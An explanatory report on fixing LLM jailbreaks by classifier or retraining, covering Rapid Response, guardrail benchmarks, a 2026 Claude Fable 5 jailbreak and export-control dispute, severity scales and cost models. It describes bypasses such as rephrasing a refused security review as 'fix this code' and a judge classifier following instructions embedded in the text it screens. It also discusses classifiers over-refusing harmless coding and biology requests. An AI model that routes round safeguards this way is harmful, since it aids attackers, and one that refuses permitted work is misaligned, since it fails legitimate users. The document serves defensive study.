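Peng and colleagues assumed that some attacks would succeed, so in 2024 they proposed Rapid Response, a way to block similar attacks quickly. They took one successful example of each jailbreak technique and asked a language model to summarise how it worked. The model then wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, a step they called proliferation.

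They tried five ways to use the variants. The best was fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, an open input classifier with 8 billion parameters, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training prompts unchanged.

They tested the method with six techniques on three guarded models, including GPT-4o. With one example of each technique, the method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, a more than 240-fold reduction. For altered versions of each technique, such as those using a different cipher, it cut the rate by 93.6%, a more than 15-fold reduction. Averaged over both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier had trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had trained on the full set of variants.

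Peng and colleagues don't report how long an update took, but the training formula gives an estimate. They trained the classifier on about 12,000 prompts. If the prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, training would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁷) = 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 24 minutes on the GPU in the earlier examples. Even if every prompt filled the classifier's limit of 8,192 tokens, it would take about 3.3 hours. Writing the variants and testing the result would add time, but training need not delay a fix by even a day.

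The researchers describe the rise in refusals of harmless requests as minimal for the fine-tuned classifier. But the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from WildChat and had already been filtered for inappropriate content. The researchers suspect that the classifier partly adapted to this collection. A company whose customers ask about chemistry or computer security could see more false positives.

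The 15-fold figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against entirely new jailbreaks, since even the altered attacks used techniques it had seen. The researchers chose these alterations themselves, and nobody was trying to defeat the updated classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the method worked might design attacks to evade it.

Somebody also has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume a developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards, even if not in time to stop them. They say quick repair works best when a single failure does little damage.

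Later work has treated the method as one layer of a larger defence. Two months after Peng and colleagues published it, Sharma and colleagues recommended it as a complement to constitutional classifiers. Peng worked on those classifiers and on the 2026 version. In June 2026, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in broadly the same way, using a new classifier after a report of one jailbreak technique. Evidence that the method itself works on a busy commercial service is still lacking.

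### When almost every request is harmless

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be far rarer than that. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones blocks 950. If it also flags 0.05% of the other 99,999,000, it blocks about 50,000 harmless exchanges. The share of blocked exchanges that are actually harmful is

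950 / (950 + 50,000) ≈ 1.9%,

or about one in 54. With the false positive rate at 0.38%, the classifier would block about 380,000 harmless exchanges for the same 950 harmful ones, and only one blocked exchange in 400 would be harmful.

For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall below one in 100,000. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 950 would barely raise the harmful share, so nearly all the possible improvement in this example comes from blocking fewer harmless exchanges.

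At 100 million exchanges a day, a probe that flags 5.5% of traffic would flag 5.5 million. Refusing them all would make the system unusable, so the probe sends them to a stronger classifier, which clears about 99% of them.

A developer also shouldn't treat a flag as proof that someone is dangerous. If it closed the account behind every blocked exchange, it would be acting on about 53 innocent exchanges for each harmful one. Having staff check the flags first would be expensive, because 51,000 flags a day at two minutes each is 1,700 hours of work. The developer could instead look for accounts with repeated flags, though a chemist who asks legitimate questions every day might also collect several.

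Even if a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests, someone who tries 14 different prompts has about an even chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and the developer may notice the failed ones.

The number of harmful exchanges in this example is invented, and a classifier for a more common kind of abuse would have a better ratio. Whether blocking 50,000 exchanges is acceptable depends on what the 950 harmful ones could have led to. It may be acceptable if it prevents help with a biological weapon, but hardly if it only prevents swearing.

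### Security, delay and usefulness

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented, but most companies that build on open models will use free ones. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups. Some of these used the same guardrail in a different position, either before or after the main model. They ran nine kinds of attack against Llama 3 8B and used GPT-4o to judge whether each attack succeeded. One of the attacks, X-Teaming, uses several AI agents to plan a conversation and revise their approach when an attempt fails.

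| Guardrail | Average attack success | Attacks the guardrail failed to flag | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | 91% |
| GuardReasoner, on requests | 13.5% | 28.0% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, on answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | 95% |
| WildGuard, on requests | 14.3% | 35.2% | 96% |
| Gradient Cuff, inside the model | 14.8% | 26.9% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard, on requests | 16.3% | 59.7% | 91% |
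| Llama Guard, on requests | 22.7% | 70.4% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM, on several altered copies of the request | 30.3% | 49.0% | 85% |

The middle column is often much higher than the first because the main model still refuses many attacks that the guardrail misses. Prompt Guard failed to flag about 60% of attacks, but only 16.3% succeeded.

Guardrails worked much better against fixed attacks than adaptive ones, which the averages don't show. Excluding X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, the average attack success rate was 15.2% for the unguarded model and 3.7% with GuardReasoner checking requests. GuardReasoner made no difference against X-Teaming, and most other guardrails did no better. Even guardrails that could see the conversation, not just the latest message, failed against X-Teaming more than 90% of the time.

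More thorough checks took longer. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before it decides, caused one of the longest delays and used the most memory. Most of the others added no more than half a second. A guardrail that checks requests can save time, because the main model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. A guardrail that waits for the complete answer always adds some delay. Anthropic's classifiers reduce this delay by checking the answer as the model writes it.

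The most protective guardrails also flagged some harmless prompts. One of the two versions of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful requests, flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Gradient Cuff, the most resistant to X-Teaming, flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions. At that rate, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would flag more than 8 million of them. Anthropic's 0.05% isn't directly comparable, because its classifiers cover a few weapons topics and these guardrails cover harmful content in general.

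Wang and colleagues also combine attack success, missed attacks, delay, memory and false positives into one score, weighting them equally. Prompt Guard comes first, largely because it is small and fast. GuardReasoner comes last when used to check requests, although it had the lowest attack success rate in that role. A hospital and a games company are unlikely to want the same weighting, so the separate measures are more useful than the ranking.

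### Faults in the guardrail itself

A good classifier can fail because of the software around it. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a system error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Even without such an error, a classifier that checks an answer as it is being written can react too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the point where their output classifier would have stopped it, and found that 117 of about 10,000 attacks had already produced something harmful.

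A classifier built from a language model can also be manipulated. Peng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 tended to follow instructions in the text it was supposed to judge. It blocked one of their six attacks every time until they exploited this weakness.

False positives affect some users more than others. The 0.38-point rise in Sharma and colleagues' test was an average over all kinds of conversation, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A chemistry teacher could therefore encounter many more false positives than the average user. Similarly, the probe in the 2026 system, when used on its own, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the outside classifiers did.

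System prompts fail differently, because the main model reads them and they can affect every answer. Peng and colleagues tried five methods, one of which adds a short reminder to the user's message, such as a note to follow ethical guidelines. This method needed little data, but it improved only slightly with more variants and ended up weaker than the fine-tuned classifier. It can also spoil harmless answers. In one example, a user asks the model to rephrase a question about an explosion more formally, and the reminder leads the model to add a remark about the importance of ethical principles after the rephrased question.

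Edits to a system prompt, including faulty ones, reach users within minutes. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after the company changed its instructions. xAI apologised and said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. A hurried jailbreak fix could go wrong in the same way, although this edit wasn't one, so developers have reason to test a new prompt on ordinary requests too, even though it changes no weights. Reversing a bad edit is at least much quicker than retraining.

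### Are guardrails only a stopgap?

Sceptics can point to a long record of failed defences. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders publicly broke one of the strongest methods for making models resist jailbreaks within hours of its release. They also cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who found that a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had brought only "limited progress". Constitutional classifiers partly fit this pattern, since attackers broke the 2025 design and later one of its successors. A classifier also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the main model, so anyone who gets past the classifier can use the full model.

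Getting past a guardrail often makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between these scores worries them because attackers may find a disguise that lowers performance even less.

Developers reply that a guardrail doesn't have to stop every harmful answer to prevent serious harm. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project that succeeds only if every step does. They assume that an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers in place, they assume that the novice gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance to 50%. The average chance per step is then

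0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

For a ten-step task, the classifiers reduce the chance of finishing from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For 50 steps, the estimated reduction is a factor of about 100,000. The assumptions about jailbreaks are cautious in one respect, because they are based on the most successful attacker. But the calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice can't correct a mistake by asking again. This compounding doesn't protect against harm that needs only one good answer, and a universal jailbreak would raise the chance of success per step again.

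Adding guardrails makes an attack harder if they have different weaknesses. Two guardrails that each miss 10% of attacks let only 1% past both if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. The low agreement between Anthropic's probe and its outside classifiers is therefore an advantage. The earlier pair of classifiers was weaker than it looked because neither could detect the connection between a coded request and its answer.

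An independent test in July 2026 gives the developers' argument some support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with its automated tools. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

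FAR.AI attributes the strong results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Its test can't separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the main models' own training, so the guardrails may account for only part of the results. The prices are for an attacker who does little beyond running the tools. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and it doesn't claim that the two strongest systems are secure.

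Even if $14,000 is a fair estimate, that cost deters only people who can't or won't pay it, and only as long as no one publishes a working jailbreak. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for their purposes, better guardrails on Fable 5 won't stop them.

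## What did fixing the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak involve?

Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak by training a new classifier and reported no change to the main model. It was under unusual pressure because a US government order had already led it to withdraw the model. The company, officials and outside experts disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to need a fix.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
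|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers have found |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
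| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces the new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces a retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 |

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June, though press counts differ slightly. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes a 20-day showdown, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19 days.

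### The safety margin

Anthropic had expected people to try to misuse Fable 5 for hacking. It says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

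Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to tell four kinds of request apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), breaking into a client's network to test it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can better control who has access |
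| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests.

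Suppose a classifier could calculate the exact probability that a request is harmful. Without a margin, it might block only requests above 50%. With a wide margin, it might block everything above 2%, although 49 out of 50 requests at that boundary would be harmless. A dangerous request would then have to look almost certainly harmless to get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks that make every request look slightly safer than it is. A harmless request near the boundary may then get through, but a request for ransomware probably won't.

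Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users noticed immediately. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to be sent to Opus 4.8 over time. A day later, a spokesperson discussing a separate safeguard on AI research said that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to meet new threats (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Within two months, false positives had increased for programmers and decreased for people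 with biology questions.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and other Claude models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Anthropic gave their paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She described the tests in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

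Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. The test scripts could also help attackers, because a script often checks a patch by trying to trigger the flaw, which may show how to attack a computer that doesn't have the patch. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

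According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then had three calls with about six senior officials. Digital Today reports that he described the bypass as limited to one method and not a serious threat. The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and decided the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June.

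The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

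The block rate of over 99% for the reported technique is Anthropic's own figure. The company says that in the few remaining cases the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many prompts it tested, or whether any of them disguised the request in new ways. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that new disguises matter, because their retrained classifier stopped fewer attacks when they altered the technique.

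Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls, and this gives its approval some credibility. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

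Anthropic gives no figure for the rise in false positives during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users already found the model too restrictive when it was first released. A developer choosing between fixes would need to know whether the classifier now interrupts an extra one in 10,000 harmless coding requests or an extra one in 100.

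Some increase was likely, because the jailbreak looked like ordinary work. Anthropic classifies fixing simple or known flaws as benign, and the Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 to fix code that contained known flaws. To block their request, the classifier has to infer from the code and the rest of the conversation why someone wants a bug fixed. An honest programmer with an insecure program may therefore look much like the researchers to the classifier.

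The fallback may also give the user much of what the classifier stopped Fable 5 from providing. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration exploit. Opus 4.8 might decline requests the system passes to it, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this. If it answers them, the new classifier's main benefit is to keep people from using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

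### How long the repair took

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, which included both engineering and negotiation, and no public account shows how long each took. Anthropic says it "moved quickly" but doesn't say when it started work on the classifier, how long training took or when the classifier was ready. If Anthropic started after the order, the work took at most 18 days, including CAISI's tests. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique, so the company could have started earlier. It could also have finished within a few days and then waited for the government.

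The order in which the models returned suggests that the negotiations mattered a good deal. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government let some organisations use it again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The timing therefore depended partly on whom the government trusted with the models, which a better classifier couldn't settle.

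The conditions for lifting the controls also went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who isn't supposed to have it. The new classifier may have reduced that risk in the department's view, but Lutnick's words don't show how much it counted.

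Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so without the order it would probably have kept Fable 5 running while it trained the classifier. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption a classifier fix normally causes.

### The dispute over how serious it was

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. The Next Web also mentions a concern, reported from anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

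Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

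Anthropic, however, said on the day of the order that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Six days later, four members of Congress asked the Department of Commerce whether the department had requested a voluntary pause or repair before issuing the order, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. In their letter, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability.

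Anthropic's main argument was that less capable models could give the same answers. It tested such models on the flaws from Amazon's report, and says that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It says that all the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker gained little from these particular answers. Anthropic therefore classes the technique as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

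The researchers tested the technique on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and many models could find them. The results don't rule out that the same request could make Fable 5 find a difficult flaw that nobody knew about. The government had some reason to worry about this, although Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos.

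Moussouris didn't consider the behaviour in the paper a bypass. People who defend software need to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and she called helping them do this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

She was partly right. If Anthropic's 99% figure is correct, the company could block this technique, at least in the form Amazon reported. But blocking it also interrupted legitimate coding and debugging more often, which is the sort of side effect she had predicted. A classifier does at least limit that side effect to the requests it blocks.

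Moussouris was one of the few outsiders who had read the paper, and she serves on a technical advisory committee at the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, though The Atlantic reported her saying that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models could already do similar code reviews, and that the controls took good tools away from defenders. Their experience makes the general point credible, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed before reading the paper, so the letter is weak evidence about the paper's contents.

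### Could anyone build a model that nobody can jailbreak?

Some officials seemed to treat any jailbreak as a failure. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen. Officials also said the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* explains that the order set up supposedly voluntary oversight, and that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the body that might have reviewed it had been set up.

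The Decoder replied that anyone who works closely with language models knows people can get past their safeguards. It suggested asking how serious a breach is and how quickly the developer responds, and warned of difficult talks if the government insisted on "unhackable" models. The Decoder doesn't show that officials demanded this, and The Next Web doesn't list it among the conditions.

Anthropic had given much the same answer on 12 June, and said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and to use monitoring to catch attacks that succeeded. It required customers' Fable 5 data to be kept for 30 days to support this monitoring, and said this had real drawbacks with customers.

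The Decoder also noted that Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if someone bypassed safeguards on science and biology. After warnings like this, Anthropic could expect governments to take reports of jailbreaks seriously. In July it published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, to give developers and officials a common standard.

### Loosening the biology classifier

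Anthropic retrained another Fable 5 classifier that summer because it was blocking too much. At launch, the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, so someone asking for help understanding a blood test would usually have received an answer from a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to cause harm with biology, for example by developing a weapon. Legitimate and harmful research can also look very similar. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad one.

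The company spent "several weeks" before 7 August preparing the replacement. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

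Anthropic doesn't say how long each step took. Training a small classifier can take less than a day, so the rules, consultation and testing probably took most of those weeks. A developer can block a whole subject quickly, but needs much more time to learn which parts of it are safe to allow.

In Anthropic's own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a question is sent to the older model, by about 85%. Anthropic gives only this percentage change, not the fallback rates themselves or how many harmful requests each version catches. A classifier can reduce fallbacks just by blocking less, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

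Both classifiers had side effects for people whose harmless work resembled the work Anthropic wanted to block. In June the people affected were mainly programmers, while the original biology classifier had affected patients, students and doctors as well as researchers.

The August update changed less for professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had become the fallback model for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it was working on a way to give trusted researchers access.

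## How can a team choose between retraining and a guardrail?

For most jailbreaks of a hosted model, a guardrail is the better first response, because it can reach users within days and its mistakes are easier to count and undo. Whether the developer should retrain as well depends largely on how much harmless work the guardrail interrupts and when the next training run starts. Many teams don't have this choice, because they can't change the model's weights.

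### What each team can change

The developer of a hosted model can use any kind of fix. A company that uses the model through an API (a connection that passes text between its software and the model) can change only what surrounds the model, unless the developer sells fine-tuning.

Limits on tools may help such a company more than any filter. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique. A jailbreak might produce an embarrassing screenshot if a shop's chatbot only answers questions about deliveries, but it could lose the shop money if the chatbot can also issue refunds. Microsoft recommends limiting what AI agents can do and requiring human approval for sensitive tasks. The shop could set a refund limit the same day, without waiting for the developer to decide what to do about the model.

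The company can also switch to another model. Gray Swan has tested 54 models against attempts to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon.

The shop probably cares more about prompt injection, where the gaps between models are wider. iAfrica reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. But a company that switches models has to repeat all its own checks, much as it would when moving to a new snapshot.

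A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can retrain it or add a filter. The team also has to do all the testing itself, which a small team may find harder than the training.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers and the people who report jailbreaks often disagree about how serious one is. Two organisations published scales in 2026 to help settle these disagreements. Anthropic released a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework by early November. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and they rate nearly the same four things.

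| What the scale rates | Anthropic's name | The Forum's name |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of attack it works for | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can find or obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

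On Anthropic's scale, the four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a publicly shared prompt that gets CJS-4 because it switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and a database attack that gets CJS-0 because it appears in common tutorials.

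The same behaviour can get different ratings at different times. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, the attacker would have gained something no other tool could provide. A model that finds it today gives the attacker nothing new, because security scanners already look for it.

The calculated level is a minimum. A developer can raise it for reasons such as a single answer being dangerous enough by itself, the jailbreak becoming worse when combined with another, or the lack of a near-term mitigation because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. For instance, two jailbreaks might both score CJS-2. A new classifier can block one within days, but nobody can block the other before the next model. The developer could raise the second to CJS-3,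 since attackers will be able to use it for months.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's version most fully. Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the other scores can move it. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero for capability gain, because attackers can already buy that service. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through its ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

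Both scales treat capability gain as the deciding factor, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Fable 5. The company helped to found the Forum, and Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the second. The principle is sensible, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute, because scoring the capability gain would have required testing the jailbreak on difficult flaws that other models miss, not just on known or planted ones.

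Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* contains the formula with which 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, scores a jailbreak out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*).

*V* is the share of developers whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of forbidden subjects it can unlock, and *F* the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 developers and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether the attacker learned anything new, so a jailbreak that made every model repeat a public tutorial could score close to 10 and still be CJS-0. The 0DIN score is more useful to a company considering switching models, because a high *V* means the alternatives probably have the same weakness.

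### What else affects the choice

A severity score shows how urgent a fix is, but not which kind to use. A classifier usually suits a narrow jailbreak, because the developer can describe what to block. A universal jailbreak may unlock subjects for which the developer has no classifier, which is a stronger reason to retrain as well. Engineers should therefore test a reported jailbreak on other subjects before they choose. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), attacks that experts put together were far more likely than random combinations to work in three or more fields.

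A classifier also works best when the text itself shows that a request is harmful, as a request for ransomware usually does. The text of a request to break into a company's network doesn't show this, because professional testers do the same thing with the owner's permission. Anthropic says legitimate testing differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authority. Retraining wouldn't solve this problem, because the main model reads the same text as the classifier. A developer can do more by checking who its customers are. A security firm that builds an assistant for its own staff already knows who they are, so it can allow requests that a public chatbot has to refuse.

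How many false positives a team can accept depends on what its users do. A homework helper loses little if it blocks questions about explosives, but an assistant for mining engineers would be useless if it did the same. In computer security, the person blocked may be trying to prevent an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore asks firms to weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders. The acceptable delay also depends on the use. A classifier that takes half a second would annoy users of a voice assistant but go unnoticed in an overnight job.

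A team that can't test the whole model shouldn't retrain it in a hurry. A support company with only 50 saved test questions, all in English, could fine-tune its model against a jailbreak and damage the model's Spanish without noticing. A new classifier can also block too many Spanish messages, but the company can find the blocked messages in its logs.

For a minor jailbreak, a team can choose based on the date of the next training run. If a run starts next week, the developer can add examples to it with little extra effort. If one finished yesterday, the fix would need a separate patch, which a minor jailbreak usually doesn't justify.

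### A worked comparison

These considerations fit into a simple model:

total cost = cost of the fix + harm while exposed + harm to legitimate use.

Suppose people use a jailbreak to cause harm 100 times a day (all the numbers here are invented). If the developer only retrains the model and the new version arrives on day 42, there are 100 × 42 = 4,200 harmful uses before the fix. If the developer also adds a guardrail on day 2 that stops 95% of them, there are 200 in the first two days and 5 a day for the next 40 days, for a total of 400, which is 3,800 fewer than with retraining alone.

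A guardrail also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose the service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. That is 10,000 a day, or 400,000 over 40 days. If the guardrail prevents 3,800 harmful uses in that time, each of which would cause $100 of damage, and costs $20,000 to build, it saves $380,000 − $20,000 = $360,000 before counting the blocked requests. It is therefore worth having if each wrongly blocked request costs less than $360,000 / 400,000 = $0.90.

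Over a longer period, the developer has more choices. It could keep the guardrail and never retrain, remove it when the new model arrives, or replace it with a looser one. Suppose retraining costs $100,000, stops 90% of the harmful uses and makes the model refuse another 2,000 harmless requests a day. The looser guardrail costs another $20,000, stops half of the harmful uses that the new model still allows, and blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day. The table gives each plan's total cost over 26 weeks, for four costs per harmless request blocked or refused.

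| Plan | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | $688,000 | $716,000 | $800,000 | $940,000 |
| Guardrail alone | $310,000 | $490,000 | $1,030,000 | $1,930,000 |
| Guardrail until the retrained model arrives | $368,000 | $436,000 | $640,000 | $980,000 |
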